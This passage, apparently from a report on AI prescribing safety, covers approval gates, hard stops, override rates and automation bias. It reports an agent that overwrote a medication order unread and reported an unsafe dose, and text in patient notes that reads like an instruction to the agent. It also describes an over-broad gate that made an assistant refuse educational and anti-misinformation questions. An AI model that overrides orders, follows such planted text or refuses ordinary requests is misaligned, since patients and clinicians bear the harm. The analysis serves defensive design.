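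Next, software checks that the patient's data are complete and recent. For digoxin, it needs his weight, allergies and current drugs, and fresh results for creatinine and potassium. Even a fresh creatinine result can overstate kidney function, because creatinine takes days to reflect a sudden drop. A record can also look complete when it is not. HL7's *CDS Service Specification*, a guide to machine-readable drug-interaction rules, gives the example of a doctor prescribing warfarin to a patient who takes an antidepressant that adds to the bleeding risk. The patient has not agreed to share the antidepressant prescription, so neither the doctor nor software with the same access can see it.

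Fixed rules then test the proposal. Unlike a language model, they give the same answer every time. The rule for kidney function can come straight from the drug's label. FDA's *LANOXIN (digoxin) tablets, for oral use* estimates how much digoxin the body loses each day:

daily loss (%) = 14 + creatinine clearance / 5

The label's formula for estimating a man's creatinine clearance is (140 − age) / creatinine. This patient's clearance has fallen from 70 to about 30 mL/min, which cuts the share of digoxin he loses each day from 28% to 20%. On an unchanged dose, his digoxin level would settle at 28/20, or 1.4, times its earlier value of 0.9 µg/L. If amiodarone raised it by a further 70%, a commonly quoted average, the level would settle at 0.9 × 1.4 × 1.7, or about 2.1 µg/L. FDA associates levels above 2 µg/L with more toxicity and no extra benefit. On the halved dose, the level would settle at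 about 1.1 µg/L.

The table runs the proposal through a short set of rules. The thresholds are illustrative, and a hospital would set its own.

| Check | Rule for digoxin | If the rule is not met | This patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Creatinine and potassium from the past 24 hours; weight, allergies and drug list present | Block; request what is missing | Complete |
| Allergy | No recorded reaction to digoxin | Block | Pass |
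| Dose limit | New dose no higher than FDA's figure for weight and kidney function | Block | Pass: 125 µg, limit 187.5 µg |
| Interaction | If amiodarone is new, digoxin falls by at least 30% | Block; warn that the current dose is too high | Pass: falls by 50% |
| Risk tier | A named clinician approves every digoxin change | Keep as draft | High risk |
| Deadline | Clinician answers before the next dose | Escalate | Due by 8 a.m. Saturday |
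| Expiry | No new relevant result or drug since approval | Cancel approval; run the checks again | Nothing new |

The rules have to compare the new dose with the old one. *The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) includes a sample specification for a dosing adviser that shows what can go wrong otherwise. Before any dosing recommendation, software checks the patient's allergies and current drugs for contraindications. If it finds one, it blocks the recommendation and puts the case in a high-severity queue. If a rule treated digoxin with amiodarone as a contraindication, the software would block the dose reduction that makes the combination safer for this man, and he would stay on 250 µg while the case waited. The sample check also leaves out kidney function. Kumar and Jha offer the specification as an illustration and have not tested it on patients. It usefully requires every recommendation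 to cite an approved pharmacology source, makes a clinical safety committee responsible for the rules, and requires the medical director and head of information security to sign off each new version.

After applying the rules, the software assigns the drug change a risk tier. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order for AI agents generally, in which software first rejects any action on a forbidden list, then allows any on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The tier depends on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. A digoxin change is high-risk on both counts because the drug can cause fatal heart rhythms and nobody can take back a dose once the patient has swallowed it.

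The case then goes to a clinician with the authority and knowledge to decide it, here the cardiologist who started amiodarone, not the GP who has renewed the digoxin for years. Some hospitals may also want a pharmacist's approval, which would make this dual control. The approver needs to see the old and new doses, the dates of the results, the date of the last digoxin change and the reason for the proposed change.

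The clinician can approve, edit or reject the change. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found this three-way choice in LangChain, a toolkit for building AI agents. Editing matters because the published advice leaves room for judgement. Pharmacist's Letter's *more drug interaction alerts for amiodarone* recommended cutting digoxin by 30% to 50%, while EBM Consult cites advice to cut it by at least half. Neither figure accounts for falling kidney function. Based on FDA's kidney table alone, this man would take 187.5 µg, and halving that gives about 94 µg. The cardiologist could average that dose by alternating 125 µg and 62.5 µg tablets. On the same assumptions, his digoxin level would settle at about 0.8 instead of 1.1.

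The software has to check an edited order against its rules again, because a typing error can be as dangerous as a bad recommendation. HL7's *Order Sign* defines a standard point where this check can run. When a clinician is ready to sign, the record system sends the complete draft to a checking service, and it can do the same when someone revises and re-signs an existing order. HL7's interaction guide adds an earlier check, when the prescriber selects the drug. In a teaching hospital, a junior doctor may select the drug and a senior doctor may sign the order, so both may need the warning.

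In these standard checks, the service returns a card with a warning or suggestion, which the clinician can accept, ignore or dismiss. The card doesn't block the order by itself, so the hospital has to configure its own system to refuse the order until someone has dealt with the problem.

Once the cardiologist approves, the system sends the order and books the follow-up tests in the same step. At a clearance of 30 mL/min, digoxin takes 14 days to reach steady state, according to FDA. Amiodarone is slower. According to FDA's *Cordarone (amiodarone HCl) Tablets*, it commonly takes one to three weeks to act, and its half-life after long-term treatment averages about 53 days. A single digoxin level on Monday would therefore be a poor guide to where his level will settle. He needs potassium and kidney tests within days, and digoxin levels over several weeks. If he later stops amiodarone, his digoxin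 dose may have to go back up gradually over months.

FDA recommends taking the blood sample just before the next digoxin dose, or at least six hours after the last one. EBM Consult notes that amiodarone may also move digoxin from the tissues into the blood, so some clinicians wait 8 to 10 hours after an amiodarone dose before taking the sample.

### What stops the AI from going around the gate

A model may not follow a prompt that tells it to wait for approval, so a dependable gate limits the agent to an account that can create proposals but not orders. The ordering system checks that account's permissions every time, whatever the model writes.

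Research tests often give agents more freedom than this. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a benchmark that runs agents in a realistic copy of a health-record system, gives them a tool that creates medication orders directly. That is reasonable when the patients exist only as test data. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated task in which Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model since superseded by much stronger ones, had the same freedom and tried to change a patient's metformin order without reading it. On its second attempt it overwrote an existing order, then reported a new dose of 1,500 mg twice a day, or 3,000 mg in total, which is above the usual US maximum of 2,550 mg a day. Another agent noticed that its request gave no new dose and asked for one. With a gate, Qwen's change would have been only a draft, and the dose limit would have stopped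 it.

The rules also have to be enforced outside the model, because a patient's notes may contain text that reads like an instruction, such as a pasted message to restart the old dose. Kumar and Jha assume in their specification that such text may mislead the agent. Separate software checks every action the agent attempts, so the limits still apply if the agent is misled.

### Why an approval covers one order and can expire

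An approval should cover one exact order for one patient, based on the facts the clinician saw. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes software that enforces this for AI agents in general. The software turns each approval into a signed licence that records the approved outcome and the state of the system at the time. If the target, a value or the state changes, the licence no longer works. In the paper's example, someone approves an invoice, the company then blocks the supplier, and the earlier approval can no longer release the payment. Each licence also works only once, so a retry after a network fault cannot send the order again.

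Approvals go out of date even when nobody makes a mistake. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often this happens in five simulated computer systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals that were correct when given had become wrong eight simulator steps later. The researchers then added a check that estimates how long an approval will stay valid:

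time left = distance from the safety limit / recent rate of change

If the man's potassium is 3.9 mmol/L, the lower limit is 3.5 and the result has been changing by about 0.1 a day, the approval would last about four days. The check cut the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. It can still fail if something changes suddenly, and it may reject approvals that were still valid. None of the five systems was medical, so the percentages don't measure how quickly drug approvals expire.

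Most orders are sent within seconds of approval, but the gap is much longer when a clinician approves a dose increase for next month or a titration plan with several steps. In those cases, a relevant new result should cancel the approval. The approval should also have an end date, because a patient who misses a blood test has no new result to trigger a cancellation. But asking for fresh approval after every routine blood test would exhaust doctors. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that too many repeat requests cause fatigue and lead people to grant broad, standing permission instead.

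### Missing answers, faults and the log

If a safety check does not run, the change should stay blocked. Many decision-support systems warn only when they find a problem, so a checking service that has crashed can look the same to the prescriber as one that has found nothing wrong. HL7's interaction guide also allows for more limited checks when a record system shares less data. The gate should therefore open only on an explicit all-clear, such as "interaction check completed at 16:05, no unresolved problems", and treat a missing response as a failure.

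Every step also has to leave a record. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, call for logging the data, prompts, models, tools, settings and approvals behind each action. FHIR has standard record types for this, but Ye and colleagues find that systems built from many tools and services often cannot trace an action from start to finish. The log also needs the version of each rule, so that if a hospital changes its digoxin limit on Thursday, an investigator can tell which limit applied on Wednesday. It should also include rejected and edited proposals, since they show how often the AI's first answer was not good enough.

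### When the blocked change is the safer one

A gate that blocks a dose reduction can leave the patient on a dose that has become dangerous, whereas one that blocks an increase usually leaves them on a dose that was already working. General designs for approving AI actions often don't distinguish between these cases. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), the organisation chooses whether a request that times out is cancelled or held. Either way, the man on digoxin gets another 250 µg on Saturday morning.

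His digoxin level would take time to become toxic. If amiodarone reached its full effect at once and only slowed the removal of digoxin, his level would rise from 0.9 to about 1.3 µg/L after three days and 1.6 after a week, and would pass 2 after about two and a half weeks. If amiodarone also moves digoxin out of the tissues, the level would rise faster. Low potassium, which diuretics often cause in people with heart failure, could bring on toxicity sooner. The FDA warns that toxicity can look like worsening heart failure, so a doctor who has not seen the waiting request might raise the dose.

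Even after a late approval, the drug level takes time to fall. If the cardiologist halved the dose after a week, the level would still be about 1.3 a week later. The approval deadline should depend on when the patient's next dose is due and how quickly harm could build up, so a standard 72-hour limit would be wrong for many drugs. In this case, the request could go to the on-call doctor if the cardiologist has not answered by 8 p.m., and to the ward pharmacist early the next morning.

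The hospital also needs to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. For digoxin, it could authorise the pharmacist to withhold Saturday's dose until a doctor decides. The patient would lose at most about a fifth of the digoxin in his body by Sunday, so one missed dose is a small risk for most patients. For Parkinson's medicines, withholding a dose would be the wrong default. HL7's data standard also allows automatic follow-on orders called "reflex orders", in which the system acts on a result because a clinician authorised that response in the original prescription. For example, a cardiologist prescribing digoxin could instruct the system to withhold the next dose if potassium falls below 3.0 mmol/L.

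Clinicians need a way to bypass the approval queue in an emergency. If the man developed a dangerously slow heartbeat, the doctor treating him should be able to stop digoxin at once through the ordinary prescribing system, with a reason logged and a review afterwards. The AI agent should not have access to this bypass, because if it wrongly judged a case to be urgent, it could approve its own proposal.

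### A gate can cover too much

Applying drug-safety checks to everything an AI system writes can make the system worse. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, built a clinical assistant from several cooperating AI agents and tested it on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's set of 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations. It included a safety gate that checked drugs against the patient's condition. If the assistant had to translate a leaflet recommending loperamide for diarrhoea in a patient with a fever, for instance, the gate made it refuse or add a warning, because loperamide can be dangerous in infectious diarrhoea.

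The gate originally applied only to writing tasks. When the researchers extended it to all tasks, the overall score fell by 13.8 points in a 50-sample test. The assistant began refusing educational questions just because they mentioned a drug. It also refused requests for help countering misinformation, such as a doctor's request for talking points to use with a colleague who believed that vaccines cause autism. The researchers fixed this by limiting the gate to prescriptive output, such as a translated prescription or discharge instructions.

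The size of the drop is uncertain. Cruz and Rey-Blanco put the sampling error on the full benchmark at about 2.3 points, which implies roughly 7 points on 50 samples. The test also scored written answers, with no patients waiting for treatment. Still, hospital clinicians would easily recognise the cause. A prescribing gate should apply when software tries to change treatment, but a doctor who asks how amiodarone affects digoxin should get an answer without an approval request.

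### Levels of autonomy

Several researchers have ranked medical AI by how much it may do without a person. Ye and colleagues use four levels.

| Level | What the software may do | Example with digoxin |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Explain, without advice for a particular patient | Describe the signs of digoxin toxicity |
| L1 | Extract and combine information | List the man's doses, creatinine results and new drugs |
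| L2 | Recommend, but take no action | Advise halving the dose; the doctor writes the order |
| L3 | Prepare actions for a clinician to review | Draft the order and tests, and queue them for sign-off |

Moving from L2 to L3 could be safer because a clinician at L2 has to copy the recommendation into an order, which takes time and can introduce errors. At L3 the software has already prepared the order, but this also makes it easier to approve without thinking. Ye and colleagues expect agents to go further and carry out low-risk actions that the organisation has approved in advance. These might include booking a potassium test but would not include changing a digoxin dose.

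Other scales use the same numbers differently. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), Level 1 software waits for a clinician to confirm every decision, and Level 2 software does more of the work before a clinician reviews it. Level 3 software runs a whole process and calls in a person only for exceptions. A "Level 3" system might need a signature for every order or for almost none, depending on which scale the seller uses.

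*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which covers AI agents of all kinds, defines five levels by the user's role. At the fourth level, the user is an "approver". The agent asks for approval only when it fails or reaches a risky step, and the user can set some of those conditions beforehand. If the agent does not recognise that a step is risky, it does not ask the user. This makes the arrangement looser than a prescribing gate, where fixed software determines which changes need a clinician's approval.

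Hospitals remain cautious about AI autonomy. In the interview study *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), people working on healthcare AI described tight limits even on administrative tasks, and one said, "we don't like autonomy here."

### Insulin pumps use limits instead of approvals

A system that adjusts an insulin pump every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, too many for anyone to approve. Automated insulin delivery therefore relies on limits that people set in advance and that software enforces on every dose.

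*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes such a system in which a language model chooses the doses. Two small open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, learn to imitate a specialised insulin controller and to give a reason for each dose. The model's dose goes to a fixed program that can reduce or reject it, and only that program's output reaches the pump.

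The program's main limit is a cap on active insulin, meaning insulin the body has not yet used up. If the cap is 5 units, the patient has 3 active units and the model proposes 4 more, the program delivers 2. If glucose is already low and dropping fast, for example below 100 mg/dL (5.6 mmol/L) and falling by more than 2 mg/dL a minute, the program cancels any extra dose and leaves only the background supply. The program also compares the model's explanation with its dose. If the explanation describes rapidly falling glucose but the dose is large, the program discards the order, returns to a preset background rate and alerts a person.

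Sarkar tested the system on ten simulated adults and ten simulated adolescents and compared it with a conventional insulin schedule, which had information about meals that the language models lacked. "Extreme glucose" means a reading below 40 or above 600 mg/dL.

| Patients | Controller | Time in target range | Extreme glucose rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 73.5% | 1.60% |
| Adults | Conventional schedule | 69.8% | 0.35% |
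| Adolescents | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 1.48% |
| Adolescents | Conventional schedule | 70.2% | 0.00% |

The language model kept adults in range for longer, but extreme readings were more than four times as common as under the conventional schedule. The limits evidently did not prevent every dangerous episode. They can stop a single absurd dose but may allow a series of slightly wrong ones, and they cannot make up for too little insulin. The missing meal information may also explain some of the difference.

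Fixed limits can also be wrong for a particular patient. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight kinds of dosing program to respect safety limits in a diabetes simulator. Many broke those limits when tested on simulated patients they had not trained on. The researchers then added a "shield", software that predicts how glucose will respond to each likely dose and steers the program away from dangerous doses. Time in the target glucose range rose by 13% to 14% for two of the stronger programs.

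The shield blocks all insulin and calls for carbohydrate when glucose falls below 60 mg/dL. Above 80, it makes risky doses less likely but does not forbid them. Between 60 and 80, it pauses its predictions, because small errors there made it call for carbohydrate repeatedly. Kwon and colleagues added the pause to keep control steady, but it means the shield does least when glucose is already low or nearly low.

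Insulin suits this approach because a sensor reports the result within minutes and the pump can cut the next dose straight away. Digoxin has no such sensor, and by the time a blood test shows a mistake, the patient has already taken several more doses.

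## Do hard stops prevent dangerous prescriptions, and what harm do they cause?

A hard stop can prevent far more risky orders than an alert the prescriber can dismiss, but it can also keep patients from drugs they need. A randomised trial in Philadelphia found both effects, and a university ethics board ended it early. Whether a hard stop is worth the risk depends on how often the software is wrong and how easily a prescriber with a good reason can override the stop.

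### Where each kind of alert interrupts

The mildest alerts are passive. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, studied a hospital in Seoul where a warning appears under the prescription while the doctor is typing and disappears once the doctor corrects the order. The doctor can also ignore the warning and continue with the order.

A soft stop requires the prescriber to respond to an alert before continuing. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, describe one at primary-care practices attached to two Harvard teaching hospitals. When two drugs were likely to cause serious injury together, the prescriber had to cancel the order or pick a reason for overriding the alert, such as "will monitor as recommended". For life-threatening combinations, the same system used a hard stop, which let the prescriber continue only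 after discontinuing the interacting drug.

Some designs fall in between. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes a system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan that requires doctors to enter a password to override an interaction alert. Other systems release the order only after a call to a pharmacist or specialist. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, calls this kind of alert a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians can get past it, but the designers deliberately made that inconvenient.

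Hard stops usually appear late in prescribing. Powers and colleagues at Yale reviewed 32 studies of hard stops, and TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that the most common trigger was placing the order. By then the prescriber has chosen the drug and may be about to move on to the next patient.

### The Philadelphia trial

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published the trial, on warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, in 2010. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and raises the risk of bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to a near-hard stop or to usual practice. Nearly all the clinicians were doctors in training, according to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*.

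In the near-hard-stop group, the system displayed a pop-up message that it could not process the order when a clinician ordered either drug for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both together. To proceed, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or enter the reason for the antibiotic as prevention of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber to warn about the combination. The trial therefore compared the block with a pharmacist's warning, which is a harder test than comparing it with no intervention.

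The researchers counted a response as "desired" if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert.

| | Near-hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered | 83 | 128 |

The effect is large, but the measure favours the block. A pharmacist may take longer than ten minutes to ring, so the control group could have changed some orders after the count ended. The measure also counts every abandoned order as a success, even when the patient needed the drug.

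Four patients in the near-hard-stop group had to wait for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Strom thought the delays probably happened because clinicians hit the block partway through prescribing, got distracted by something else and never called the pharmacy. Penn Medicine says that none of the four patients was harmed, but the ethics board stopped the trial in February 2007, after six months.

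The board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the block was so obviously better that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. It allowed the study to go ahead only with monitoring for harm. Without that monitoring, the hospitals would probably have seen the fall in risky orders but missed the delays.

Four delays in 194 alerts is about 2%, although with so few events the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 5%. For every 100 alerts, the block halted about 44 more orders than the pharmacists' calls did, and it delayed treatment for two patients. If one in 50 patients who took both drugs under ordinary monitoring had a serious bleed, halting those 44 orders would prevent about one bleed for every two delays. In an editorial on the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital judged that patients who missed the antibiotic faced a greater risk from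 the delay than from the combination, because the antibiotic is the best drug for some serious infections.

The pop-up also gave clinicians too few options, because it only blocked the order. A patient can often take both drugs safely if someone lowers the warfarin dose and tests the INR within days, which was the reference answer in Wu and colleagues' similar test case.

### What other trials and reviews found

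A soft stop did much less. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested one on orders that combined warfarin with NSAIDs, the group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. Clinicians were no more likely to drop the order when the alert required a response (25% of alerts) than when it was an ordinary passive one (28%).

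In the Yale review, four of the 32 studies compared hard and soft stops directly, and three of those also favoured the hard stop. But no study compared how often the two kinds of alert led to adverse events, so the comparison covers the benefit of blocking but not its main harm. TechTarget reports that care delivery improved in 11 of the 15 studies that examined it, while patients' health improved in only half of the studies that measured it.

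Some clinicians worked around hard stops. When one hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before finishing a note, they avoided the template and documentation did not improve. In another study, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the alert threshold. False entries are worse than an ignored warning because other staff and software will later rely on them. Clinicians accepted hard stops more readily where designers responded quickly to complaints, and in one study the researchers attributed acceptance to how rarely the hard stops appeared.

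*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) is a broader review of 69 studies covering prescribing alerts of every kind. It found a benefit to prescribing in 58 of them. Non-randomised studies, which are a weaker design, found a benefit more often (50 of 56) than randomised trials did (8 of 13). Few of the 69 studies measured what happened to patients. The Philadelphia trial is now well over a decade old, but it remains the clearest test of whether a medication block causes harm as well as preventing it.

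### The arithmetic of false alarms

Hospitals cannot get Philadelphia's reduction in risky orders everywhere by turning every alert into a block, because most alerts are wrong. Suppose 1% of orders are dangerous. An alert has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it fires on 90% of dangerous orders, and 90% specificity, meaning that it does not fire on 90% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 orders, 100 are dangerous and the alert fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 990 of the 9,900 safe orders. That makes 1,080 alerts, and only 90 of them, or 8.3%, are right. In general, if *p* is the share of orders that are dangerous:

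share of alerts that are right = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

| Dangerous orders | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts per 10,000 orders | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 1,080 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 100% | 90% | 1,090 | 9.2% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 189 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 109 | 8.3% |
| 17% | 90% | 90% | 2,360 | 64.8% |

Catching every dangerous order barely increases the share of alerts that are correct, because false alarms come from the much larger number of safe orders. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% increases that share greatly. But if the error is ten times rarer, only 8.3% of alerts are correct even at 99% specificity.

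A prescriber who judged every case perfectly would override 92% of the warnings from the alert in the first row. If that alert were a hard stop, and 2% of blocks delayed treatment as in Philadelphia, it would catch 90 dangerous orders and delay treatment for about 22 patients. At 99% specificity, it would catch the same 90 orders and delay treatment for about four patients. The 2% comes from one trial of one drug pair, so these estimates are only rough.

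The last row matters for AI. The Malaysian vancomycin system TDM-AID broke a preset safety limit in 5 of 30 cases (17%). If an AI system errs that often, the alert that was nearly always wrong about doctors' orders would be right about two times in three. A rule that produces too many false alarms to impose on clinicians may therefore still be a sensible check on software. As a hospital improves its AI system, it should expect a growing share of the alerts to be false.

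### Why a high override rate does not prove carelessness

Observed override rates are close to the calculated ones. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *MARD* (2026), which presents an AI model for predicting drug interactions, cites a meta-analysis of 16 studies in which prescribers overrode 90% of interaction alerts.

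In the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, clinicians who went back through the records judged 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. For interaction alerts, the range was 0% to 95%. Some of that spread must come from differences in the clinicians' criteria, since two intensive-care studies with overlapping dates in 2016 reported 0% and 82%. Overriding an alert can do harm. All five studies that looked for adverse drug events found more of them after inappropriate overrides.

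Two studies of the same Harvard-affiliated practices over the same three years show that the override rate is a poor guide to whether overrides are appropriate. Slight and colleagues found that prescribers overrode 60.2% of 24,849 interaction alerts. They then checked eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. Even in this group, 338 of 496 (68.2%) were appropriate. The inappropriate overrides included dangerous combinations, such as sildenafil (Viagra) with nitroglycerin, which can make blood pressure collapse.

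*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined alerts about drugs and doses unsuitable for patients with poor kidney function. The override rate was somewhat higher, at 78.2%, but a far smaller share of the overrides was appropriate, at 85 of the 289 examined (29.4%). The share was 28.4% among the heaviest overriders and 31.6% among everyone else, so disciplining prescribers by override rate would hardly have picked out those with the worst judgement.

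Renewals made up most of the overrides in this second study. The usual reason given was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, which is weak evidence of safety if the patient's kidney function has since declined. Reviewers agreed with about a third of the renewal overrides. An AI system that renews prescriptions because the patient tolerated the drug before would make the same mistake.

An override that was reasonable at the time can also turn out badly if nobody follows it up. Slight and colleagues checked 121 appropriate overrides in which the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient, and found that only 43 (35.5%) were followed by monitoring. Software could book the blood test as soon as the prescriber selects monitoring as the reason for the override. A stronger warning would not fix this problem, because these prescribers had already accepted that the patient needed monitoring.

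Timing explains some overrides. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, watched 18 prescribers on three cardiac wards at a London hospital. The abstract gives an override rate of 69% for 199 alerts, but the detailed results list 119 alerts and 77 overrides, or 65%. The rate was 80% on ward rounds and 51% at other times. One alert prompted prescribers to assess the patient's risk of blood clots. It appeared while junior doctors were typing in the decisions of a senior colleague who was already walking to the next bed. When they overrode it, they were often postponing the assessment, which they usually did in the afternoon.

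That alert also caused a failure much like the ones in Philadelphia. It blocked each new drug until the doctor completed the assessment or selected an override, which took a few seconds. One doctor, entering a long list of drugs, forgot to select the override for potassium replacement and learned that the order had not gone through only when someone asked why the patient was not getting the potassium.

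Prescribers respond less well to alerts as they receive more of them. Alert fatigue is the tendency to give each warning less thought after seeing many unhelpful ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes it as a shift from deliberate judgement to habit. In Seoul, doctors overrode 61.9% of 2.7 million alerts, none of which blocked anything. Cha and colleagues found that the override rate began to climb after about a year and rose most among doctors who received the most alerts. Growing familiarity with the system could account for part of the increase.

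But fatigue did not make doctors override alerts indiscriminately. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied the emergency department of an academic hospital in Seoul, where doctors overrode 57.1% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 68.6% for the least ill.

### Filtering alerts, with and without AI

The best evidence for filtering comes from a trial without AI in nine intensive care units, where researchers switched off all drug interaction alerts except those for high-risk combinations. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* reports that patients then received 12% fewer high-risk combinations. The 2025 review by Bell and colleagues adds that they spent less time in intensive care. *MARD* argues that prescribers ignore interaction alerts because the content is vague, not because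 there are too many, so its model predicts how two drugs interact as well as whether they do. Clearer alerts may well help, but the ICU trial suggests that the number matters too.

AI could go further by using patient data to decide which alerts to show. A 2024 scoping review found that this reduced inappropriate alerts, but AHRQ PSNet's *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (2024) notes that none of the studies had tested its model on outside data. The 2026 review of alert fatigue still describes AI filtering as feasible in single-site studies.

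MedAware is a commercial system that looks for prescriptions that do not fit the patient. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a 2026 collection of case studies, reports results from Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules. Its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes. If the last figure is a rate per alert, as seems likely, the total number of changes fell by about 90%. That would be a good result if the older rules had mostly prompted trivial changes, but a bad one if MedAware was missing real errors.

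The same source describes a study at two Boston hospitals that suggests MedAware finds fewer errors and different ones. The existing system would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's 10,668 alerts. Reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample of the alerts clinically valid, far more than the 8% in the worked example, but about one in five was still wrong, which is too many for a hard stop.

How developers train a filter matters as much as how many alerts it removes. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a 2026 study, warns that training a filter on past overrides to hide the alerts prescribers usually dismiss can perpetuate poor decisions. Prescribers dismissed 78% of the kidney alerts, for example, and about 70% of the dismissals that reviewers checked were mistakes. A filter trained on those dismissals would learn to hide warnings that patients needed.

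The allergy study uses evidence about the patient instead. If the record shows that someone labelled allergic to a drug has since taken it without a reaction, the software can treat the next alert as a likely false alarm. Much of this evidence is in free-text notes, which language models can read. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a 2026 review, describes HELIOT, a prototype that combines such notes with data on each drug's ingredients. HELIOT outperformed conventional rules, but the test used synthetic patients. The review also notes that letting such a tool rewrite the allergy record would give it much more responsibility, because a mistake there would suppress every later warning about the drug. Hiding a single alert is less risky, and a hospital can reduce the risk further by exempting its hard stops from filtering.

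### When a hard stop is justified

Strom argued for using hard stops very sparingly, where there is no alternative. His example was isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, prescribed to a pregnant woman. Unlike the combination he tested, that prescription suits a hard stop.

| Order | Legitimate exceptions | Safe alternative | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotretinoin in pregnancy | Almost none | Other acne treatments | Hard stop |
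| Daily methotrexate for arthritis | None; the dose is weekly, though some cancer patients take it daily | Weekly dose | Hard stop, if the reason for treatment is on record |
| Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | Common: about 300 patients a year at the Philadelphia hospitals | Often another antibiotic, but not always an equally good one | Soft stop that offers a lower warfarin dose and an INR test |

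A hard stop should target an error that is rare and does more harm than an occasional delay. If prescribers make the same mistake every day, the hospital would do better to remove the cause than to keep blocking them, for example by making weekly methotrexate the default. But rarity makes false alarms more likely, as calculated earlier, so a hard stop needs a rule that almost never blocks safe orders. A rule against daily methotrexate for patients with no cancer diagnosis can meet that standard if the diagnosis list is up to date, but a model's estimate that a dose is probably too high usually can't.

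The alert should include a safe alternative, so that the prescriber can switch to it without starting again. For exceptions, prescribers need a way past the block that is quick, available at any hour and hard to forget. In Philadelphia, distracted clinicians probably never made the call to the pharmacy, and on the London ward a doctor forgot an override that took seconds. In both places the order failed and the prescriber had to remember to return to it. An approval gate that keeps the blocked order as a draft, assigned to a named person with a deadline, removes the need to remember. The hospital could also have the block alert the pharmacist, who then rings the prescriber.

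## Do clinicians notice when the AI's recommendation is wrong?

An approval gate protects patients only if the person approving recognises a bad recommendation. Clinicians stop most extreme errors but miss many ordinary ones, and wrong advice can lead them to make more mistakes than they would with no advice. In a simulated intensive care ward, doctors stopped 83% of dangerously wrong AI doses. In a simulated prescribing system, medical students missed 78% of dangerous orders when the software failed to flag them, compared with 49% without the software.

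Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice, or its lack of a warning, without enough scrutiny. This bias leads clinicians to act on wrong advice (commission errors), such as the NHS model's unnecessary recommendation to lower a man's apixaban dose. They also miss problems that the software did not flag (omission errors), such as the missing folic acid that the same model did not detect in a man on methotrexate.

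### Medical students and faulty alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list of requested drugs included one that was clearly unsafe for that patient. The software correctly warned about the unsafe drug for three patients, missed it and warned about a safe drug instead for another three, and gave no alerts for the last three. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check them against a built-in drug reference.

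| Software | Missed the unsafe drug | Wrongly left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
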